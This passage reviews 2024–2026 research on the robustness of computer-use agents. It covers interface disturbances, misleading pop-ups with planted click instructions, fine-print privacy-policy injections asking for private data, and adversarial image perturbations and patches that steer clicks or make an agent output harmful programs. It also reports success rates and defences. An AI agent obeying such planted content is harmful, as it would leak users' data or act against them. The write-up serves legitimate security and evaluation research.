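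When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The scores reflect efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level.

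The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6. An agent can therefore do badly in an unfamiliar environment because it forgets what it has just learned there, rather than because it relies on a shortcut.

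The results show that a general model can work out unknown rules by trying things, at least when the picture is simple and there are few possible actions. They provide little evidence about how well models handle screenshots of ordinary software. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, which real interfaces depend on. They also have no usual place for a "Confirm" button, so a model can't fail a level by clicking there out of habit, and it doesn't have to find a small icon in a crowded toolbar. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores on the benchmark more than planning does, but perception there means making sense of a grid of colour numbers.

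One of these skills can be a poor predictor of another. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which Lu and colleagues tested, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up but 2.0% on the moving-view drag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long tasks in real desktop software.

The instructions may be part of the reason. In ARC-AGI-3, the model is told that it is playing a game, so it has reason to expect unknown rules. Lu and colleagues told the model only to place the shape in the outline, and in two thirds of the drag cases the first screenshot was the same as in the ordinary version. It was therefore reasonable at first to assume that the cursor would behave normally. Continuing to assume this after the view had moved was a mistake, which general models made about as often as specialised ones.

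## Interruptions, delays and confusing labels: the RealGUINoise experiment

An ordinary disturbance, such as a cookie banner over the search box, can also make an agent fail on a familiar screen with familiar controls. The agent might rely on a shortcut, such as clicking where the search box usually is, and hit the banner instead. It could also recover badly or run out of steps. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such disturbances reduced the performance of seven agent systems, each consisting of a general model and the software that operates it.

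### Four groups of disturbance

The benchmark has 207 tasks. Of these, 172 use saved copies of websites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, and 35 use five open-source Android apps. Each task has an undisturbed version and a disturbed one. Each system attempted each version three times, with at most ten steps per attempt.

The 42 kinds of disturbance fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Relative loss |
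|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A page loads slowly; a phone call fills the screen | 35.3% |
| Logical | A label is misleading; the text is in a regional dialect | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A menu appears only under the pointer; the page scrolls sideways | 23.1% |
| Visual | A cookie banner covers the page; the text is tiny or pale | 16.0% |

The relative loss is the drop in the success rate divided by the success rate without disturbances. It ranged from almost nothing to 100% for individual kinds of disturbance, but each kind has only about five tasks, so the group figures are more reliable.

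### Success in one of three attempts

A system passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds, which hides some unreliability. For example, a system that succeeds on 70% of single attempts would pass 97.3% of tasks (1 − 0.3³) if the attempts were independent. If a disturbance cut the single-attempt rate to 50%, the system would still pass 87.5%. The measured pass rate would fall by 10% in relative terms, but the success rate for a user who runs each task once would fall by 29%.

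GPT-5.5 judged every run. In a pilot study, its verdicts matched human verdicts 94.4% of the time on success and 97.2% on safety, which would be consistent with 34 and 35 matches out of 36 runs.

All seven systems did worse when disturbed. The web system OpenManus had the smallest relative loss, at 13.8%. Results for four others show how much the relative loss depends on the starting score.

| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Points lost | Relative loss |
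|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 | 78.6% |

The first three lost about 14 points each, yet their relative losses range from 16.6% to 42.9%. (WebVoyager's percentages don't match any whole number of tasks out of 172, so it seems to have attempted a different number.)

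Six of the systems run on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, runs on Claude Opus 4.8. These are general models, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of screens can't explain the losses. OpenManus lost the least and AppAgent lost the most, though both use GPT-5.5. Their tasks differed, but AppAgent also lost more than twice as many points as Mobile-Agent-E, which used the same model on the same phone tasks. A similar gap between a fine-tuned agent and a general model could therefore come from the software around the models.

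The phone results rest on only 35 tasks. AppAgent completed 14 without disturbances and 3 with them, while Mobile-Agent-E went from 14 to 9. AppAgent's drop is unlikely to be chance. Even if the 3 tasks it completed with disturbances were all ones it had failed without them, losing 14 tasks and gaining 3 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. For Mobile-Agent-E, losing five tasks and gaining none would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

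Wu and colleagues also report each system's loss from visual disturbances alone. The figures for the two phone systems are consistent with a drop from 8 completed tasks to 3 for AppAgent and from 8 to 7 for Mobile-Agent-E. If so, on the remaining phone tasks, which involved calls, notifications and the on-screen keyboard, AppAgent fell from 6 to 0 and Mobile-Agent-E from 6 to 2. Neither system completed any task interrupted by a call or a notification.

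### Visual changes that leave the button in place

Three systems that click coordinates lost between 6.6% and 12.5% under visual disturbances, while three that choose from identified screen elements lost between 20.0% and 62.5%. The smaller losses are weak evidence that clicking coordinates doesn't make an agent brittle, because the visual disturbances are a poor test for position shortcuts, whichever way an agent clicks. Many of them change only fonts, colours or contrast, so an agent that had memorised a button's position would still hit it.

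OpenManus lost 6.2% under visual disturbances even though it received no screenshots. Some of these disturbances, such as banners, also change the page's underlying content, which could have affected OpenManus. A loss that small could also be ordinary variation between runs.

### Running out of steps

The ten-step limit may help explain why temporal disturbances harm performance most. An agent that needs eight steps on the undisturbed page has two left for waiting, reloading or dismissing a call.

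In one shopping run, the agent quickly used up its steps because of a deceptive banner rather than a delay. It had to find a white dress, but it clicked the banner, landed on another page, opened that page's source code and searched it for "white dress" and then "dress". It then went back and used the shop's search box, but reached the step limit before it could report a result.

People finished all the pilot tasks within the ten-step limit, so the limit isn't unreasonable. But the pilot covered only a sample of tasks, and some temporal disturbances look very hard to get past. One shows an error message with a retry button that leads back to the same error. If a few such tasks were practically impossible, they would inflate the loss attributed to temporal disturbances.

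A longer step limit doesn't remove the problem. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 steps, and pop-ups still cut GPT-5.2's score from 55.5% to 39.8% while its average run grew from 66 steps to 78.

### What counts as unsafe

The safety score is the share of runs with no unsafe action or outcome, judged against a list written for each task. Claude Computer Use's score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web and desktop systems. On phones, Mobile-Agent-E's fell from 100% to 80.0% and AppAgent's from 100% to 54.3%.

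Part of this drop comes from the design of the test. Some disturbances can send the agent to a page that reads "You are hijacked!", which counts as an unsafe outcome. In one run, an agent typed its query into a search pop-up added by the benchmark and landed on that page. The undisturbed version had no such pop-up, so the same agent could have looked safe without being any more careful. A fairer baseline would include a similar trap on an otherwise ordinary page.

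### Comparing the sequences of actions

The third measure, the action difference rate (ADR), compares the steps of a disturbed run with those of an undisturbed one:

ADR = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*N* is the number of steps in the undisturbed run. *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted steps in the alignment that needs the fewest changes. Two steps match if they start from equivalent screens, have the same effect and lead to equivalent screens.

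If an undisturbed run has four steps and the disturbed run closes a banner before taking the same four, the one insertion gives an ADR of 0.25, even though closing the banner was correct. The ADR also depends on the length of the undisturbed run, so two extra steps add 0.2 if that run has ten steps and 1.0 if it has two.

Average ADR ranged from 0.79 for AppAgent to 1.34 for Self-Operating Computer. AppAgent had the lowest success rate when disturbed and Self-Operating Computer the highest, so a low ADR does not indicate robustness. An agent that gives up before doing anything gets an ADR of 1, because every step counts as deleted. An agent that tries several ways around an obstacle can score much higher and still finish the task.

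When both runs succeeded, the average was still 0.81, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a substantial change in behaviour. They had three undisturbed runs of each task but don't report how much those differed from one another, so it's unclear how much of the 0.81 is ordinary variation.

The results for single disturbances suggest that ordinary variation between runs isn't the whole explanation. Among successful pairs, the average difference was 0.24 when a shadow was added to the text and 1.60 when a pop-up had a very small close button. If undisturbed runs usually differed by about 0.8, the shadow should have produced a similar average. But each average comes from a few tasks of different lengths, so 0.24 is only a rough estimate of ordinary variation.

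### Interrupting interface-trained agents

Evidence about interface-trained agents has to come from other tests. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interrupted 152 tasks in everyday Android apps with battery warnings, permission requests, crashes and similar events. The counts below are inferred from the paper's percentages.

| Agent | Kind | Passed undisturbed | Passed interrupted | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
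|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | General | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | Interface-trained | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Interface-trained | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues measure robustness as the share of tasks an agent passed without interruptions that it passes again with them. The two interface-trained agents score lowest, UI-TARS at 48% and AgentCPM-GUI at 40%. But UI-TARS also passed 23 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. Interruptions seldom make a task easier, so most of those gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, which would also have turned some successes into failures. UI-TARS had a net loss of 17 tasks, about the same as Gemini's 18.

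AgentCPM-GUI's net loss of 50 tasks is much harder to dismiss. In an extra test, dialogs could not be closed and offered only the longer route, such as "Install Now". AgentCPM-GUI passed 9.3% of the tasks it had originally passed, compared with 82.4% when it could also close the dialog. A habit of pressing "Close" would produce that result, but the longer route also takes more steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, fell from 96.2% to 41.3%, so the problem can appear without interface training. Testing the MiniCPM-V model that AgentCPM-GUI was built from would show how much the interface training contributed.

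On desktop tasks, the comparison is reversed. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine disturbances to OSWorld in *AgentHijack*. Their published averages appear to include the undisturbed score. Excluding that score, three versions of UI-TARS lost between 21% and 27% of their starting scores, and six general models lost between 31% and 65%. The general models completed only 4% to 11% of the tasks without disturbances, so their percentage losses are unreliable.

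UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.2% without disturbances. Its score fell most sharply, to 10.3% with pop-ups, 10.5% with a login check and 11.7% with a changed screen resolution. The drop with the changed resolution resembles those on zoomed pages in GUI-Perturbed. The pop-up illustrated in the paper contains an instruction to click particular coordinates, so it also tests whether an agent obeys planted text.

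Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*. They ran 236 Android tasks with ten kinds of disturbance, including unexpected windows, frozen screens and clicks that the test software moved off target. Like Wu and colleagues, they counted a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeded. MAI-UI-8B, which was trained on interfaces, passed 53.4% of tasks without disturbances and an average of 48.7% with them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related general-purpose model, fell from 52.1% to 46.3%. If MAI-UI was trained from a similar model, the weakness was there before interface training and remained after it.

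Gan and colleagues also trained two interface agents further by reinforcement learning, on either undisturbed tasks or tasks with one kind of disturbance.

| Agent and test | Before | After undisturbed practice | After disturbed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B, undisturbed | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, unexpected windows | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, loops | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
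| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, undisturbed | 29.7% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, unexpected windows | 28.0% | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, loops | 20.8% | 21.2% | 21.6% |

After training on undisturbed tasks, GUI-Owl did slightly better on the test with unexpected windows, but most of what it had learned didn't help there. It improved more on the undisturbed test, so the gap between the two scores widened from 19.9 points to 24.6. A developer who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that training had made the agent more brittle.

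Training with unexpected windows raised both agents' scores on tasks with such windows by 8 to 11 points and barely lowered their scores on undisturbed tasks. The agents seem to have failed because they had too little training on interruptions, which is a simpler explanation than reliance on a shortcut. But each version was trained on the same kind of disturbance it was tested on, so the gains don't show that it could handle a new kind.

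Training barely helped when the disturbance trapped the agent in a repeating cycle of screens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what came before. GRPO may also have provided little training signal if whole groups of attempts failed. Supervised fine-tuning on recordings of successful escapes from loops would avoid that limitation, but the experiment didn't include any such recordings.

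## Misleading pop-ups, advertisements and fine print

The disturbances in RealGUINoise mostly imitate accidents, but a pop-up written for the agent to read can do more damage. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024; published at ACL 2025) added such pop-ups to 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that depend on pictures. It tested five general models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

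Each pop-up had a short phrase echoing the user's request, an instruction to click, and a fake button. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Test | Steps that clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot only | 93.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% |
| OSWorld, set-of-marks | 92.4% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| VisualWebArena, set-of-marks | 73.1% | 53.3% | 45.8% |

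The study's best-known figures are 92.7% for OSWorld (the first two rows combined) and 73.1% for VisualWebArena. Each is the percentage of steps with a pop-up on the screen in which the agent clicked on it, rather than a percentage of tasks. A click had no effect, and the agent usually faced a pop-up again at the next step, so one stuck agent could add many clicks to the total. In a real attack, however, the first click might be the only one that matters.

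Average task success fell from 34.7% to 18.5%, a relative loss of 47%. The loss was much smaller on VisualWebArena, where agents could finish over half of the tasks within five steps and were allowed up to 30.

### What made the agents click

An agent might click a misleading pop-up out of visual habit, such as pressing anything that looks like an "OK" button. It might obey text on the screen as if the user had written it. Or it might make a reasonable mistake that people also make on the same page. Zhang and colleagues varied the pop-ups and the agent's instructions, which helps to separate habit from obedience. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up, for GPT-4-Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

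| Version | OSWorld, screenshot | OSWorld, set-of-marks | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Attacker guesses the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Agent has orders to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Agent has orders to ignore pop-ups and any on-screen instructions to click | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

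The agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so the text caused most of the clicks. In a sample of 50 successful attacks on screenshot agents, 88% of the agents' written reasons mentioned the coordinates given in the pop-up's instruction to click.

A habit of pressing "OK" may also have contributed. Of the same 50 reasons, 52% mentioned the "OK" button, and replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" lowered the screenshot agent's rate from 93.3% to 66.5%. But the new word is also a warning, so the drop doesn't show how much the habit contributed.

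The standard pop-up attack is close to a worst case because the attacker knows what the user asked for. An advertiser usually wouldn't know this, and attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen.

Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Repeating a warning at every step worked better, but GPT-4-Turbo still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of the OSWorld tasks. A small change to the pop-up's wording raised that share to 44%, although the agent clicked it in only 10.4% of steps. If each step carries an independent 10.4% risk, the chance of at least one click reaches 44% after just over five steps. The agent completed 8% to 10% of the tasks with these warnings, compared with 18% without pop-ups.

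Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not ones fine-tuned on recorded interface use. Anthropic had trained one of them, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to operate computers, but the other four clicked the pop-ups at similarly high rates. Fine-tuning on fixed screens is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the clicks.

### General and specialised agents among distractions

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, compared eight general models with two specialised interface agents, CogAgent and SeeClick. This study, also from ACL 2025, used content that was irrelevant to the user's goal but not hostile. Its 1,198 simulated screens covered four settings:

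- a pop-up offering something the user didn't ask for
- a fake result among real search results
- an invented product among real recommendations
- chat messages suggesting a different action

In each pair below, the first figure is the share of correct actions and the second is the share that followed the distraction. The rest were invalid or unrelated actions.

| Model | Pop-ups | Search | Recommendations | Chat |
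|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General* | | | | |
| Average of eight | 32.5% / 22.2% | 68.9% / 21.7% | 79.1% / 16.5% | 10.7% / 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% / 6.5% | 94.0% / 2.4% | 92.0% / 8.0% | 24.5% / 19.1% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 0.3% / 15.9% | 38.4% / 45.6% | 79.0% / 19.3% | 5.5% / 4.5% |
| *Interface-specialised* | | | | |
| CogAgent | 52.7% / 30.6% | 79.2% / 12.4% | 75.0% / 22.7% | 6.4% / 1.8% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% / 2.2% | 25.6% / 11.2% | 86.9% / 13.1% | 8.2% / 0.9% |

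SeeClick was distracted 6.8% of the time on average across the four settings, much less often than the general models, which averaged about 18%. CogAgent, the other specialised agent, averaged 16.8%, close to the general models' average and higher than GPT-4o's 9.1%. The claim by Ma and colleagues that both specialised agents were distracted much less often than general models therefore holds only for SeeClick.

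SeeClick's low rate of following distractions is also partly due to missed clicks. On pop-up screens, 91% of its actions were invalid, and a click that hits nothing can't land on a distraction. The scoring made invalid actions more likely for specialised agents, which had to give coordinates inside the right box, while general models only had to name the right element in words.

To take perception out of the test, Ma and colleagues gave the agents a list of the available actions. On pop-up screens, SeeClick then chose correctly 78.3% of the time and followed the distraction 12.4%. Qwen-VL-chat, a general model from the family SeeClick is based on, chose correctly 19.5% of the time and followed the distraction 75.9%. From this comparison, interface training seems to have taught SeeClick to close unwanted pop-ups. CogAgent did less well than SeeClick, choosing correctly 43.4% of the time and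 following the distraction 53.3%.

SeeClick provides one of the clearest examples of a position shortcut in these experiments. When a pop-up appeared, the agent often clicked the extreme top right corner of the screen and missed the close button, which is commonly at the top right of the pop-up itself. On search pages, it often clicked the search bar when it should have opened a result.

Ma and colleagues conclude that interface training helps agents stay on task but can introduce shortcuts. The high score with the list supports this, since SeeClick apparently knew what to do but gave the wrong location. However, the paper doesn't report what share of the misses landed in the corner. Testing pop-ups with the cross at the top left would show whether the agent looks for the cross.

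General models had a different problem with pop-ups. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the clickable elements before acting, the share of its actions that were correct on screens with pop-ups fell from 86.6% to 38.3%. It listed controls visible behind the pop-up and then tried to use them before closing it.

Ma and colleagues also tried training Llama-3.1-8B to put the user's goal first, using text instructions with a marker around the one it should follow. On chat screens described in words, correct choices rose from 31.8% to 40.9%, but on pop-up screens they rose only from 37.0% to 37.3%. The team suggests that closing a box has little obvious connection to the user's goal, so a stronger focus on the goal doesn't help much.

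### Colour, size and position without deception

Any visual habits an agent has should also appear on pages that aren't designed to mislead. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and changed the appearance or position of the first item on each, leaving its text the same. Four agents could scroll through the page and click any item, 50 times for each of 48 changes.

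| Agent | Original page | Most clicks | Fewest clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (larger text) | 6.0% (moved to sidebar) |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% (moved to sidebar) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (item enlarged by half) | 6.0% (slightly blurred picture) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (moved to the end) |

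Across agents and sites, a coloured background raised an item's click rate by 11.7 points on average. Moving the item down the page lowered the rate in nearly every case. On the Booking page, UI-TARS chose the first hotel in 18% of trials but never chose it after it was moved to the middle. Fonts and text colours usually had little effect.

The two general models, Qwen3-VL and GLM, had the largest increases. UI-TARS, which has specialised interface training, gained at most 15 points from any change, so these results aren't evidence that interface training makes an agent easier to sway. The highest and lowest of the 48 results are probably partly due to chance. GLM's results conflict with a simple rule that bright colours attract clicks, because one purple background cut its rate to 6.0%. Some changes didn't apply to every site, so the averages don't all cover the same pages.

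Choosing the first suitable hotel isn't an error in the way clicking a fake button is. The agent may also never have scrolled far enough to see the item. UI-TARS mentioned the item in its written reasoning in 55.6% of trials on the original pages, but in 28.6% when the item was listed last. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people also favour large, colourful items near the top of a page, but they didn't test people on the study's pages.

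These preferences can still matter to a user, because a seller who pays for a larger, brighter listing could get more of an agent's purchases without offering a better product.

### People on the same pages

Zhang and colleagues assumed that experienced people would ignore their pop-ups, but didn't check. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents and people the same altered pages. They made six misleading versions of each of 39 web tasks, such as booking a flight or renting a car. Six agents tried all 234 pages, and 39 people tried six each.

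In fine-print injection, a privacy policy appeared before the task was finished. Its text contained instructions to hand over private information and a plausible excuse for collecting it. The table shows how often each kind of page misled the agents.

| What the page contained | OpenAI's Operator | Five other agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in a privacy policy | 17.9% | 41.0–74.4% | 89.7% |
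| A field asking for irrelevant private data | 7.7% | 17.9–76.9% | 74.4% |
| A paid subscription already switched on | 74.4% | 87.2–100% | 76.9% |
| An emotional appeal to switch one on | 0.0% | 0.0–2.6% | 69.2% |
| A link to a phishing page | 0.0% | 2.6–38.5% | 38.5% |
| A link that froze the page | 0.0% | 0.0–17.9% | 10.3% |

The privacy-policy test defined failure differently for agents and people. An agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering private information that the task didn't need. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents failed because they gave every line of the policy equal weight, and people failed because they accepted it without reading. However, the study recorded only clicks and entries, not what anyone read.

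Two of the agents ran on text-only models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, although the paper describes all six agents as working from screenshots. These two followed the privacy policy 59.0% and 71.8% of the time, respectively, so this failure doesn't require a fault in vision.

The results of the two subscription tests may have the same explanation. An agent that changes only what its task requires will leave a paid option switched on and ignore an appeal to switch one on. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument. Leaving the option on is a fault if the user ends up paying, but it isn't obedience, and it doesn't depend on where the switch is or how it looks.

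The paper gives two figures for the share of people who left the pre-selected subscription on, 76.9% in its table and 35.9% in its text, so it is unclear how people compare with agents. People were about as careless as Operator if the table is right, but much more careful than any agent if the text is right. Participants also used invented identities and had none of their own money at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

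Operator scored better, but it completed only 26% to 51% of the tasks, depending on the kind of page, and an agent that stops early has fewer chances to be misled. GPT-4o completed at least 97%.

### How far the rates have fallen

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an AI model reads. Developers now measure a model's resistance to it before release, and newer results are far better than those from 2024.

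The clearest improvement is in a test that Anthropic ran on several of its own models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for a single attack on a model operating a computer with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Single attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% |
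| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% |

The rate fell about fortyfold between Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, whose card it published in April. In July, The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

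Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also reports that in some circumstances the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 92.7% from 2024, which counted repeated clicks on a harmless pop-up by an agent with no special protection. The newer tests count attacks that achieved a harmful goal. Running the original pop-ups on current models would give a direct comparison.

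Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that attacks against Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with up to 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which a single average does not show.

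Evidence for the other two companies is less specific. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Screens and web pages belong to the second category. Google has trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against injection in computer use, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that the company published no test results to support this.

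Google's *Chrome Security* calls an agent that reads untrusted web pages "inherently vulnerable" to injection and describes protections around the model. A second model, which never sees the untrusted content, checks each proposed action. The browser limits which sites the agent can use for a task, and the user has to confirm critical steps. Google's developer tools also include an optional scan of screenshots for hidden instructions.

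Protections of this kind can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic found that 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, compared with 1.9% against the same model with improved safeguards. The attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts in each environment.

All of these recent figures are for large general models. The nearest evidence for small interface-trained agents is from AgentHijack, where pop-ups greatly reduced the number of tasks UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed. The test didn't count clicks on the pop-up, so it doesn't show how often the agent followed the planted text and how often the pop-up was just in the way.

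## Small image changes computed to mislead an agent

An attacker can make an agent click the wrong thing by making a slight change to an image that, unlike a misleading pop-up, a person would probably not notice. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, looks like faint noise, but a program computes it from the model's weights so that many small changes together push the model towards a wrong output.

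### Limits on the size of the change

A screenshot stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually limit a perturbation by capping the change to each number. Under a bound of 8/255, each number can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, so 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the set of changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one and ε is the bound.

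The bound doesn't limit how many numbers change. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million of them, each with 17 options (from −8 to +8), which gives 17 to the power of three million possible patterns. A model may handle nearly all of these patterns well and still fail on a few. Random changes and computed changes therefore test different things:

average accuracy = E[1(π(*u*, *s* + *n*) ∈ *B*)]

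worst-case accuracy = E[min 1(π(*u*, *s* + δ) ∈ *B*)], taking the minimum over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here π is the agent's click, *u* the instruction, *s* the screenshot, *n* random noise and *B* the target's rectangle. The term 1(…) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Suppose that on every screen, one in a million allowed noise patterns causes a miss. If all allowed patterns are equally likely, average accuracy is 99.9999%, but worst-case accuracy is zero.

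Researchers can't test every small change to an image, so they search for one that misleads the agent. If the search fails, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Three studies let the attacker alter different amounts of the screen. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) altered whole screenshots in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered one patch of the screen, such as part of the wallpaper, in *MIP against Agent*. Seip and Hein (April 2026) altered a single product picture in an online shop in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*.

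| Study | Models attacked | Bound | Area altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround | 16/255 (6%) | Whole screen |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision, four versions | 25/255 (10%) | About a seventh of the screen |
| Seip and Hein | Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL, EvoCUA | 8/255 (3%) | One product picture |

All three assume the attacker has the weights of a model, which anyone can download if the model is open. Seip and Hein's attacker also knows the general layout of the shop, but not where the picture will appear or which products will surround it. An attacker who can't get an agent's weights has to compute the change on another model and hope it also works on the agent.

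### Grounding models under noise and under attack

Zhao and colleagues first tested OS-Atlas and UGround with ordinary image noise: random speckle, blur, and shifts in colour and contrast. The largest drop was about 5%, for OS-Atlas with blur. They then ran two attacks. The untargeted attack used only the model's image encoder and only had to make the model miss. The targeted attack used the whole model and had to move the click into an area in the top left corner covering 0.04% of the screen.

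| Model | Resolution | Correct, no attack | Correct, untargeted attack | In the corner, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | High | 82.3% | about 35% | 0.4% |
| UGround | High | 86.8% | about 52% | 9.9% |
| OS-Atlas | Low | 44.9% | about 18% | 3.7% |
| UGround | Low | 70.2% | about 21% | 23.3% |
| SeeClick | Low | 52.1% | about 13% | 76.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report untargeted attacks as the share of correct clicks lost, which the table converts into accuracy. The attacks reduced accuracy far more than the noise did. Shrinking the image also reduced accuracy a lot without any attacker, by 37 points for OS-Atlas, probably because small text and icons became hard to make out.

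The low targeted rates at high resolution were poor evidence of safety. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked OS-Atlas and UGround again with the same bound, but designed the attack around where the click would land. Their attack made the two models miss 75.1% and 72.9% of the time, compared with 58.5% and 42.2% for the best earlier method. Their targeted version moved the click to another element the attacker had chosen in 44.9% of cases for OS-Atlas and 62.7% for UGround. Earlier methods reached only 13.1% and 15.6% on the same task, so the higher rates aren't fully explained by real buttons being easier targets than a tiny area in the corner.

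Zhao and colleagues computed each perturbation for one screenshot and didn't try it on other screens or models. The untargeted attack doesn't use the instruction, so it might work for any request about the same screen, but they didn't test that. All three models had interface training, and they didn't test a base model for comparison, so it's unclear from the results whether that training made the models easier or harder to attack. SeeClick was by far the easiest to steer, but it is built on the older Qwen-VL, while the other two are built on Qwen2-VL.

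### Patches hidden in a screenshot

Aichberger and colleagues tried to make the agent do something harmful, not just miss its target. When the patch appeared in its screenshot, the agent was meant to output a short program that opened an unwanted website or filled the computer's memory. An attempt succeeded only if the output matched the program exactly. These success rates are for a model that always chose its most likely next word.

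| The patch was made for | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One screen and one request | The same screen and request | 100% |
| One screen and one request | New requests, same screen | 57–100% |
| One screen and one request | New screens, same request | 0% |
| 12 screens and 12 requests | New screens and requests | 100% |
| 12 screens and 12 requests | As above, with different software labelling the screen | 40–98% |
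| Three models at once | Those models, new screens and requests | 100% |
| Three models at once | A fourth model | 0% |

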